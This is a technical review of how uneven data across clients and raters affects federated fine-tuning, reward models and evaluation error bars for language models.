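On the parliamentary text, the pre-trained federated models had lower average perplexity than the pooled model. Most of that advantage comes from Spanish, where the pooled model's perplexity was 13.9, against about 6 for both federated models. Without Spanish, pooled training and the random division both average 5.6.

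For machine translation, Weller and colleagues tested only a pre-trained model with 418 million weights, and the two ways of dividing the data among clients gave nearly the same result. On United Nations text, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 37.0 with a random division and 36.7 when each client had a different language pair. Training on the pooled data gave 35.8.

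The models that started from random weights made 50 passes over the news data and the pre-trained model made 10, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of longer training. The differences between clients were also easy for one model to handle, because the language of a text is evident from the text itself and pre-training on many languages had already taught the model to tell them apart. The result is therefore weak evidence about clients who label the same text differently, or about a client whose language was missing from pre-training.

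### One round of training in place of several

If pre-trained models drift little, clients might not need to average their models repeatedly. In *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) compared one round of averaging with the usual several. They fine-tuned models of 1.1 to 13 billion weights on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), Wizard (instructions with answers), or both, for either three rounds or one round with the same total number of local steps. They tested the models on MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and open conversation, which GPT-4 scored. They also trained an image generator, which gave almost identical results after one round and after five.

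Their explanation is a bound on the difference ε between the weights after one long round and the weights after T rounds of k steps:

‖ε‖ ≤ L × τ × Tk × m × ‖w₀‖

Here w₀ is the starting weights, m is the number of clients, and L is the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights. τ is the largest change in the weights during training, relative to the size of w₀. Wang and colleagues estimate that L and τ are much smaller for large pre-trained models than for small models trained from scratch, and large models also need fewer steps.

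The proof compares the two procedures step by step. In the single long round, a client computes each gradient at its own weights. With several rounds, it computes the gradient at weights that restarted from the latest average. By smoothness, the two gradients differ by at most L times the distance between those two sets of weights. Neither set is further than τ‖w₀‖ from the start, so the proof puts τ‖w₀‖ in place of the distance and adds up over steps and clients. (The triangle inequality gives twice that value, which changes only the constant.)

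The bound has no term for how different the clients are, because the proof substitutes the largest possible distance between the two sets of weights. If all clients had the same data and took the same steps, the average would equal each client's own model. The distance would then be zero, and one round would give exactly the same result as three. The bound is valid for both identical clients and clients with opposite labels, but it is equally large in both cases.

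Other parts of the bound are also loose. The server averages the clients' updates instead of adding them, so the factor m is unnecessary. The bound also omits the learning rate η. With η included, it is informative only if η × L × (T − 1)k is less than 1, because the assumption about τ already keeps each model within τ‖w₀‖ of the start, and so keeps any two models within 2τ‖w₀‖ of each other.

A small ε would not show that heterogeneity is harmless either, because ε compares one round with several, and several rounds can converge to a point other than the pooled optimum, as FedAvg does in the two-client example.

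Clients held strongly different data in only one setting, where ten had MMLU questions and ten others had Wizard instructions. In the other settings, ten clients received random shares of one dataset. The table gives accuracy on ARC Challenge after training on the mixture of MMLU and Wizard data.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, three rounds | LoRA, one round | All weights, three rounds | All weights, one round |
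|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 35.4% | 36.7% | 36.3% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 40.3% | 42.1% | 42.2% | 37.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama, 7 billion | 45.7% | 51.2% | 52.1% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| Llama, 13 billion | 51.8% | 55.6% | 56.7% | 42.8% | 40.2% |

With LoRA, one round and three rounds scored within about a point of each other. This is meaningful for the two Llama models, which gained 4 to 6 points from fine-tuning, but it means little for TinyLlama, which barely changed. Training all the weights made every model worse than before, so those columns only compare how much harm one round and three rounds did.

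The methods differ more clearly in their conversation scores. After training on the mixture, LoRA scored higher with one round than with three on all four models, while training all the weights scored lower with one round on all four, by 0.1 to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. This fits the bound's dependence on τ, since LoRA changes the weights less. But Wang and colleagues suggest that one round may work better with a learning rate that falls more slowly, so the schedule may explain part of the difference.

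This setting has no control that splits the same mixture randomly among 20 clients, so the effect of the separation is unknown. The test is also mild in one respect, because the prompt shows whether it is an exam question or an open instruction. For image models, *Single-Round Scalable Analytic Federated Learning* (2025) still describes a noticeable accuracy gap between single-round and repeated averaging, especially under strong heterogeneity.

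### Averaging specialists of different sizes

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned separate copies of Google's PaLM-2 on eight kinds of task, such as summarisation, sentiment analysis and question answering, and merged two, four, six or eight of them once. This amounts to one round of FedAvg in which every client has a different task, so it is a tougher test of a single average. The researchers varied the model's size (1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights) and its starting weights (PaLM-2 as pre-trained, or after further training to follow instructions). They merged the copies by plain averaging and by three refinements of it.

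Specialists that started from the instruction-trained model merged better at every model size, and the advantage grew with the number of specialists. Larger models also merged better, whichever weights they started from, and the choice of merging method mattered less for them. On kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on, a model merged from eight large specialists often did better than a single model trained on all eight tasks together.

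The instruction training excluded the eight tasks, so it did not teach their answers in advance. It probably helped by giving the specialists less to learn, which would keep their weights closer together. The experiment doesn't show whether further rounds would have improved the merged models. Like the mixture of MMLU and Wizard, it uses tasks that can be identified from the prompt.

### Does pre-training remove the harm or delay it?

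Ju, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Theoretically Quantify the Impacts of Local Updates*, argue that a good start helps only for a while and leaves the harm from heterogeneity in place. They analyse a linear model in which client k's outputs are y = x·wₖ plus noise. Each client has its own true weights wₖ, so the same input gets different outputs from different clients, which is posterior drift. The target is the average of the wₖ. With fresh data in every round and one local step per round, the expected squared distance from the target after t rounds is

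Hᵗ × d₀² + G × (1 − Hᵗ) / (1 − H)

where d₀ is the distance from the starting weights to the target, and H is below 1 if the learning rate is small enough. G grows with the noise in the outputs and with the average squared distance of the wₖ from the target. The first term shrinks to zero as training goes on. The second grows towards G/(1 − H) and doesn't depend on the start.

The table applies this formula to their simulation's setting of 3 clients, 200 weights and 50 new examples per client in each round, with an assumed learning rate of 0.1.

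| Rounds | Error from a start at distance 1 | Error from a start at distance 0.5 | Part of the error due to differences between clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.164 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.016 |
| 30 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Unlimited | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.019 |

After three rounds, better starting weights remove most of the error, and the differences between clients hardly matter. After 30 rounds, the starting weights hardly matter, and the differences between clients account for about a third of the error. It can therefore be right to conclude that pre-training is very valuable or that it does nothing about heterogeneity, depending on when the run stops. These round numbers don't carry over to language models, which may take thousands of local steps per round.

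Length of training explains only part of the disagreement, because the two sides also measure different things. With one local step per round and every client taking part, FedAvg matches pooled training. The error in the last column would therefore also appear in pooled training, and an IID control like the one Nguyen and colleagues used would show no gap. The formula describes gradient noise from sources that disagree. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduces it from 0.019 to 0.0017. The theory also covers several local steps, where drift can occur, but the simplified formula for that case assumes that clients don't differ.

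The linear model also leaves out one way pre-training could reduce the lasting harm. Its curvature is the same at all weights, so a better start can only shorten the distance to the target. A neural network's curvature depends on its weights, and Nguyen and colleagues found it lower at pre-trained weights. In the two-client example, lower curvature brought the point where FedAvg settles close to the pooled optimum. Pre-training could have a similar effect if the curvature stayed low throughout training, but Nguyen and colleagues measured it only at the start.

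The experiments give some evidence against the view that pre-training only delays the harm. On the parliamentary text, Weller and colleagues trained the pre-trained model for 100 passes over the data, and separating the languages still did no damage. Nguyen and colleagues ran 1,050 rounds on Stack Overflow, but only some of the 10,815 clients took part in each round, so many may have taken part only a few times. Neither experiment was designed to include strong posterior drift, the case that Ju and colleagues analyse.

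Earlier findings don't settle whether pre-training helps with heterogeneous data. Nguyen and colleagues report that the 2018 paper *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* found no such benefit. They also cite 2022 experiments on images by Hong-You Chen and colleagues as showing that pre-training closes the gap between FedAvg and pooled training, while Ju and colleagues cite the same experiments as showing that pre-training cannot solve the problems of heterogeneous data. Both descriptions could fit a result in which pre-training closes most of the gap.

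A more direct test would be to fine-tune a language model on the pooled data, run one federated round from the result, and measure how much the loss rises. Unlike a comparison of final accuracies, this would separate lasting bias from slow convergence. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) argues that the harm from non-IID data depends on how far the clients' average update moves the model from the optimum, and that this movement is close to zero in practical tasks even when individual clients' gradients differ greatly. In the two-client example, the average update does move the model away from the optimum, so non-IID data does cause harm there.

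### Tests on models with billions of weights

Training a model of 8 billion weights from a random start on a few thousand examples makes little sense, so tests on current models lack Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of random and pre-trained starting weights. Most measure how close federated fine-tuning comes to pooled fine-tuning from the same pre-trained model.

Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*. They fine-tuned nine models of 1.5 to 9 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families among others, on two sets of medical exam questions and two sets of financial texts with sentiment labels. Five clients held the data, with α at 0.7 or 1, and trained for four rounds of one epoch each. The table gives the average number of points by which federated LoRA fell short of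 pooled LoRA, so a negative number means that federated training did better.

| Dataset | Models | Each client alone | Federated | Range across models, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical) | 9 | 10.4 | 0.7 | −2.0 to 2.6 |
| MedMCQA (medical) | 9 | 17.1 | 2.2 | −4.3 to 11.9 |
| FPB (financial) | 7 | 23.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 to 4.2 |
| FiQA-SA (financial) | 7 | 19.3 | −0.4 | −1.7 to 1.3 |

Federated training recovers most of what a client loses by training alone. The 11.9-point loss occurred in one medical model, FineMedLM-o1, which lost only 2.5 points with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. Each run used one random seed, so a single bad run could explain the 11.9-point loss.

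Neither model size nor starting weights had a consistent effect on how much accuracy these models lost with federated rather than pooled training. On FPB, the 1.5-billion-weight model lost 4.2 points, the two 4-billion-weight models lost 2.2 on average, and the four larger ones lost 1.5. On MedQA, however, the smallest model did better with federated training. Medical pre-training raised II-Medical-8B's accuracy but did not prevent the loss. The two medical models fell furthest behind their pooled versions on MedQA, by 2.6 and 2.3 points.

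The skew in the medical data is also artificial. The label is the letter of the correct option, so one client holds many questions whose answer is C and another holds many whose answer is A, which is not how hospitals differ. The experiments also lack an IID federated run, so the effect of the skew itself is unknown.

Other recent tests vary the skew itself. *FedSODA* (2025), which prunes the model so that clients train a smaller one, divided mathematics problems and film reviews among ten clients at three levels of label skew. Its accuracy with LLaMA3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B fell only slightly as the skew rose. *SMELL* (2026), by contrast, reports an increase in perplexity in eight of nine runs with LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia text, with 10 to 50 clients and α from 0.1 to 0.5, and concludes that non-IID data may make federated learning less effective. However, it tests a method that saves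 memory by training on selected tokens, and the clients selected only 20% to 46% of the tokens that a central selection would have chosen. Some of the harm may therefore come from choosing the wrong tokens rather than from drift.

*FedKRSO* (2026) states that heterogeneous data harms RoBERTa-large less than RoBERTa-base when both are trained with LoRA. Its example figures come from IID clients, where LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.63 points on the larger model and 1.07 on the smaller. They show that LoRA trails full fine-tuning by less on a larger model, which would be true even if heterogeneity harmed both models equally. To show that size protects against non-IID data, an experiment would have to measure the gap between IID and non-IID results for each model and compare the two gaps.

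## Evidence from real users: preference ratings and training on devices

Unlike most artificial partitions, preference ratings contain real disagreement, because developers collect them by asking many people which of several answers they like best.

### How ratings become a reward

Developers usually fine-tune chat models on such ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person reads a prompt with two or more responses and picks the best. The developer trains a reward model, which gives each response a number r, to predict these choices. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model,

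P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

so equal rewards mean a 50% chance and a difference of 1 means 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model until its responses earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the same probabilities without a separate reward model.

The reward model's input does not identify the person who made the choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of users who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. The same prompt and responses then have different labels, which is posterior drift, and no pooled reward model can predict both choices.

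### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public preference datasets record which person made each choice. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the US and UK censuses. Each person held about six conversations on topics they chose. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, the person rated each answer on a slider, and the conversation continued with the top-rated model.

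People's backgrounds partly predicted what they talked about, which is covariate shift. Of the coefficients linking topics to traits such as age and religion, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

People also wanted different things from a language model. On average, they rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about the importance of alignment with their values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. When Kirk and colleagues grouped near-identical prompts, such as questions about whether God exists, people's preferences still differed.

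Their other results are harder to interpret. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But each group probably had around 100 people or fewer, and Kirk and colleagues found that the top ten models were almost tied in samples of 100. In the US sample, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time when shown with up to three others. This figure doesn't measure stable differences in taste, since the same person may prefer different models for different questions.

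PRISM's ratings cannot be used to measure disagreement directly, because participants wrote their own prompts and so rated different responses. For this reason, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) could not use the original ratings. Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues' dataset, has choices from at least ten people for each of 2,582 prompts.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
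|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they come from | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Opening responses | Independent answers from up to four of 21 models | Mostly one model's answers, written to reflect different values |

Before collecting it, they surveyed 15,000 people, with a representative sample of 3,000 in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. For most prompts, the responses varied along one of two scales from research on world values: traditional to secular, and survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country and much less between countries. Almost all the English answers from 21 language models were both secular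 and self-expressive, but only 41% of people's scores fell in that range.

Some of the spread between people must be chance, because each person saw only about seven prompts on each of the two scales. Someone who picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses would typically score 0.15 away from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale.

The survey also found a problem with the usual way of collecting ratings, in which developers sample the responses independently. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four such responses included a traditional one. When a set has none, people who would prefer a traditional answer can't show it, so the ratings understate how much people's preferences differ. Asking one model for four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

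To test the consequences, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses to PRISM prompts as if it always favoured one value, then fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. Models trained on PRISM's original responses moved towards the chosen value little more often than chance, while those trained on the varied responses beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the simulated rater had one consistent aim, the test measures what a model can learn from the responses, not how strongly real people disagree. Community Alignment has the opposite bias to PRISM because its responses differ in values by design, so it may overstate how often people disagree about ordinary chatbot answers.

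### Why pooled ratings amount to a Borda count

When people disagree, a pooled reward model must still put all responses in a single order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this order follows a voting rule called the Borda count. For a set A of possible responses, the Borda count of response a is

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

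where P is the share of people who prefer a to b, and the comparison of a with itself counts as ½. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs of responses and a model that can give each response any reward. At the best fit, every response a satisfies

λ r(a) + Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

where λ is the strength of a penalty on large rewards. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response. A response with a larger sum on the right, and so a higher Borda count, must therefore have a higher reward.

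Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its raters come from high-income families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of raters are high-income and there are three possible answers, which each group values as follows.

| Answer | Value to high-income raters (80%) | Value to low-income raters (20%) | Average value | Borda count |
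|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Campus visits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 15 | 3 | 0.30 |

The grant answer has the highest average value, but the reward model ranks it last. Raising the 15 to 1,000 would not change the ranking, since people report only which answer they prefer, not by how much. Whether this is a fault depends on the case, because ranking by average value would give great weight to anyone with extreme preferences.

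The Borda count can also rank one response above another that most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B, but B's count is 0.63 and A's is 0.57, because B beats C every time. Without C, which is nobody's first choice, A would have the higher count. The reward model therefore predicts the choice between A and B wrongly for 60% of people, while a pooled classifier that treated each pair separately would be wrong for only 40%. Reducing each response to one number can thus add errors beyond those caused by ignoring who is choosing.

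Real comparisons are not random pairs, and in PRISM different people's ratings are combined only through the model's generalisation from one person's prompt to another's. Still, the theorem helps explain results on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness ratings preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness ratings and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then trained a model to predict a range of rewards for each response. Ranking responses by the bottom of that range cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

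### Reward models on people absent from training

Most users of a chat model never rate anything for its developer, so reward models need testing on people outside the training data. In *PEBS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM participants correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 other participants, compared with 50% for guessing. A 0.5-billion-parameter version scored about three percentage points lower.

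Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model on 25 splits of each dataset, leaving each person out of five of the splits. After one pass over the data, accuracy was 65% on PRISM and 72% on the English part of Community Alignment. After three passes, it fell to 63% and 69%.

These scores do not show how much less accurate the models are on unfamiliar people, because Verhoeven and colleagues did not test them on new choices by people who were in the training data. Disagreement between people can also limit the scores. If an average of only 65% of people sided with the majority on each pair, even a perfect pooled classifier would score 65%. The higher score on Community Alignment does not necessarily mean that its raters agree more, because PRISM participants compared two answers from the same model after the opening message.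 Such answers tend to be similar and so hard to rank.

Comparing predictions for the same preference pairs when they are in the training data and when they are left out gives more evidence about causes. On PRISM, the pairs that the models predicted with middling confidence in both cases often included responses that took a side on politically charged topics. Posterior drift would produce this pattern, since the response a person prefers depends on their own stance.

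The models also learned patterns that came from how researchers had built the datasets. On PRISM, the strongest predictor of a reward model's performance on a pair of responses was which language models had written them. On Community Alignment, accuracy fell sharply for people outside the training data who had at most a secondary education, about nine in ten of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or topics, and concluded that the models had memorised the recruitment wave. But education and wave almost coincide, so accuracy may also have fallen because these people prefer different answers.

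Judging whether a response suits one particular person is harder still. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses, similar to GPT-5.4. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how high any model's correlation could go. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model scored below 76% in every domain while an oracle was almost perfect, so noisy labels don't explain the gap.

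### Personalising a model for unfamiliar people

PRISM has little data per person for learning a new person's tastes. After *One Adapts to Any* (2026) dropped everyone with fewer than six dialogues, the remaining 1,287 people had six each on average. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used datasets with longer histories, such as a person's past product reviews or film tags. Its hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, takes a summary of the history and a few relevant items from it as input. It produces a LoRA correction for that person in about half a second, compared with about 20 seconds to train one.

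They tested it on randomly chosen new people and on people unlike the training population. To find the second set, they grouped people by profile similarity and held out small, isolated groups. The table shows average accuracy on three classification tasks and average error in predicting product ratings, all with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | Accuracy, random people | Accuracy, dissimilar people | Rating error, random people | Rating error, dissimilar people |
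|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 50.5% | 53.2% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Pooled LoRA | 52.2% | 53.6% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| LoRA trained on the person's own history | 56.8% | 52.8% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Hypernetwork | 58.0% | 58.1% | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Even the model without fine-tuning did slightly better on the dissimilar people in classification, so they were not harder to predict. Only comparisons between methods on the same people are therefore informative. For dissimilar people, the hypernetwork beat pooled LoRA by 4.5 points in classification and cut the rating error by more than a third. On ratings, where personal standards matter most, training on the person's own history worked better than the hypernetwork.

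These gains are larger than the roughly one point that Zhu and colleagues found for new Amazon reviewers, probably because the histories include people's past ratings and tags. Zhu and colleagues gave their model reviews without the star ratings.

Part of the improvement may not come from matching the person. For dissimilar people, the hypernetwork reached 57.0% accuracy and a rating error of 0.28 even with random profiles. With shuffled profiles, accuracy fell to 53.5%, the same as pooled LoRA, but the rating error was 0.32, still lower than pooled LoRA's.

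Training on more kinds of people helped more than training on more people. When Tan and colleagues raised the number of profile groups in training from 10 to 50, the F1 score in classification for dissimilar people rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. Using all the training users instead of a fifth of them made little difference. In the theory of pooled training, the relevant number is the number of sources, but if many users are near-copies of one another, it may be closer to the number of kinds of user.

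### Phones and other natural divisions of data

Google trains language models for Gboard, its phone keyboard, by federated learning on people's phones. The models predict the next word, suggest sentence completions and re-rank candidate words, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). Google groups the models by language and location, which probably removes some of the largest differences between the phones that train any one model.

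*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes two privacy techniques that also affect what anyone can learn about heterogeneity. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of many phones' updates, so Google cannot use individual updates to measure how far the phones' gradients diverge. Differential privacy limits each phone's influence, usually by capping the size of its update, and adds noise. A cap may shrink the updates of people with unusual language the most, because the shared model fits their writing worst.

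Gboard shows that federated training on real, non-IID text can work well enough for a widely used product, but not how much the differences between people reduce accuracy. Google has not published what people type, so outside researchers cannot randomly distribute the same text among simulated phones as an IID control, or calculate accuracy for the users for whom the model works worst.

Researchers can apply that control to public text with user names, as Nguyen and colleagues did with Stack Overflow and Reddit. *FedLLM-Bench* (2024) provides similar material for chat models, with four datasets divided by real user ID among 38 to 747 clients. Three contain instructions, one of them multilingual, and the fourth contains preferences. The clients differ in language, quality, text length, amount of data and preferences all at once, so a drop in performance on these datasets could not be traced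 to any one of these differences.

The preference dataset is the most relevant to posterior drift because each client holds one person's choices. A model trained without client drift would still face the same limit as one trained on pooled data.

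## How to measure whether heterogeneity matters in a given dataset

A developer who knows which source each example came from can check for most of these effects directly. Some checks require only counting, while others require several training runs. The table lists them roughly from least to most compute, with the two for federated data at the end.

| Measurement | What it takes | What it detects | What it misses |
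|---|---|---|---|
| Label frequencies by source | Counting | Label skew | Whether sources label the same text differently |
| Guessing the source from the text | One small classifier | Differences in what sources write | Whether those differences affect the labels |
| Accuracy by source | One fine-tuned model and many test examples per source | Sources that the model serves badly | The reason |
| Random against source-disjoint split | Two training runs, preferably repeated | Loss of accuracy on new sources | Errors that familiar sources suffer too |
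| Pooled against source-aware training | Two or more runs, each with its own tuning | The loss from ignoring the source | Differences that the model has too few examples to learn |
| Gradient diversity | One gradient from each client | Disagreement between clients | Whether the disagreement does harm |
| Shuffled control partition | Two federated runs on data that someone may pool | The harm that an uneven division does to federated training | Harm that pooled training shares |

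### Label frequencies and effective sample size

Counting how often each label occurs in each source shows how much label skew there is, and the intraclass correlation condenses the result into one number. Written ρ, it is the share of a quantity's total variance that lies between sources:

ρ = between / (between + within)

Suppose half of a site's reviewers give five stars 80% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. If a five-star review counts as 1 and any other as 0, each person's average is 0.15 away from the overall average of 0.65, so the variance between people is 0.15², or 0.0225. The variance within people is 0.205, the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.5. The share of total variance that lies between people, ρ, is therefore about 0.1. It would be 0 if everyone gave five stars equally often, and 1 if some people always did and the rest never did. *Cluster-randomized Studies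 in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments that assign whole teaching groups at random, puts most values between 0 and 0.20.

With m examples from each source, grouping multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the ratio of an estimate's variance to the variance it would have with the same number of independent examples. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For instance, if 1,000 users each wrote 100 reviews, and the correlation ρ between reviews by the same user is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. For estimating the share of five-star reviews, these 100,000 reviews carry about as much information as 9,200 independent ones.

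| Users | Reviews per user | Total reviews | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10.9 | 9,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100.9 | 9,900 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 1.9 | 52,600 |

The effective sample size can never exceed the number of users divided by ρ, so ten times as many reviews from the same people add almost nothing. Even a small ρ matters when each source contributes many examples. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a ρ of 0.01 raises the standard error by 4% with 10 observations per group, by 41% with 100, and more than threefold with 1,000.

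The effective sample size depends on what the developer wants to estimate. The 9,200 figure applies to the share of five-star reviews. If everyone who writes "arrived broken" is unhappy, ρ for that pattern is near zero, and each review with the phrase counts almost in full. A model trained on the 100,000 reviews can therefore learn much more than one trained on 9,200. Still, spreading the same amount of data over more people tends to help. Yuan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, comparing 128 examples from each of 5% of the writers with 8 examples from each of 80%. Training on more writers gave better accuracy, both for writers in the training data and for new ones.

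Label frequencies alone are a poor guide to how well a model will perform on new people. When Yuan and colleagues divided handwritten digits among artificial clients by label, label frequencies differed more than they do among real writers, but accuracy on new clients was almost the same as on clients seen in training. Dividing the digits by writer produced a clear gap between the two accuracies. A difference in label frequencies can also have several causes. For example, a reviewer who gives more high ratings may be generous or may buy better products.

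### Whether the text gives away its source

The next check is whether a small classifier trained to guess a text's source does better on held-out texts than always guessing the most common source. Geva and colleagues ran this check with annotators as the sources and could recognise some of the most prolific ones.

A random train-test split is risky when a model can recognise which source an example came from and labels correlate with source. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate this with four people whose walking speed is the only clue to whether they have Parkinson's disease. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person's ten measurements are split at random between training and test sets, a model can recognise each person by speed and recall the diagnosis,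 so it scores 100%. For a person absent from training, it would be right about half the time.

In this example, ρ for the diagnosis is 1 because each person always has the same label. When ρ is 0.1, as for Anna and Ben's ratings, recognising the writer tells a model much less about the label. A random split is therefore most misleading when the classifier can recognise writers and ρ for the labels is high.

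Recognisable sources can help a pooled model, because it can apply a different rule to each, as with Finnish and English reviews. If a classifier trained to identify a text's source fails, either the sources are alike, which is harmless, or their texts are similar but labelled differently, which is the worst case for pooling. Comparing several people's labels for the same texts can distinguish these two cases.

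### Error bars for grouped test data

The design effect also applies to test scores. Suppose a model scores 72% on 10,000 test reviews. If the reviews were independent, the standard error would be √(0.72 × 0.28 / 10,000), or 0.45 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be about ±0.9 points. But suppose they come from 100 users with 100 reviews each, and ρ is 0.1, calculated on the model's correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The standard error is then √10.9 = 3.3 times as large, and the interval is about ±2.9 points.

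A developer can calculate the interval without estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which is equivalent to

(1/n) √( Σₖ [Σᵢ (sᵢₖ − s̄)]² )

where sᵢₖ is the score on example i from source k, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of examples. For each source, one adds up the differences from the average and squares the sum. If a person's results are unrelated to one another, the positive and negative differences mostly cancel. If the model does badly on nearly everything a person writes, they accumulate.

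In results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 times for the reading test RACE-H. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Ignoring a design effect of about 3 to 6 would make them too small by that much.

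The clustered formula needs a minimum of roughly 50 sources, according to *GYROval* (2026), which also reports that with 11 to 20, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small test sets and found that both ordinary and clustered intervals missed the true value too often. A Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy, drawn from a shared distribution, did better. With five platforms in the test set, any interval for accuracy on a sixth will depend heavily on assumptions like that shared distribution, however many posts each platform supplies.

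When two models are tested on the same examples, applying the clustered formula to the differences between their scores cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If the two models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the estimated difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

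### Correcting tail accuracy for noise

Accuracy by source is noisy because each source has few test examples. If a model were right 72% of the time for everyone, and each person had 75 test reviews, the measured accuracies would still have a standard deviation of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 75), or 5.2 points, and the 10th percentile would be near 65%. On Amazon-WILDS the 10th percentile was 53.8%, so the model is less accurate for some reviewers than others. With ten reviews each, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 50%, below the Amazon figure, even if the model were equally accurate for everyone.

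Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that sampling noise inflates all six common measures of spread between groups that they examined, including the gap between the best and worst group. For the variance, the inflation equals the average noise variance, so one can subtract it:

true variance ≈ variance of measured accuracies − average of aₖ(1 − aₖ) / mₖ

where aₖ is the measured accuracy for source k and mₖ is its number of test examples.

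This correction can be estimated for the Amazon reviews by assuming that accuracies follow a normal curve, where the 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The average accuracy was 71.9%, and the 10th percentile was 18.1 points lower, which implies a standard deviation of about 14.1 points and a variance of 199. Subtracting the noise variance of about 24 leaves 175, or a standard deviation of 13.2 points, which puts the corrected 10th percentile at about 55%. The result is approximate because the real accuracies, which ranged from 12% to 100%, do not follow a normal curve exactly.

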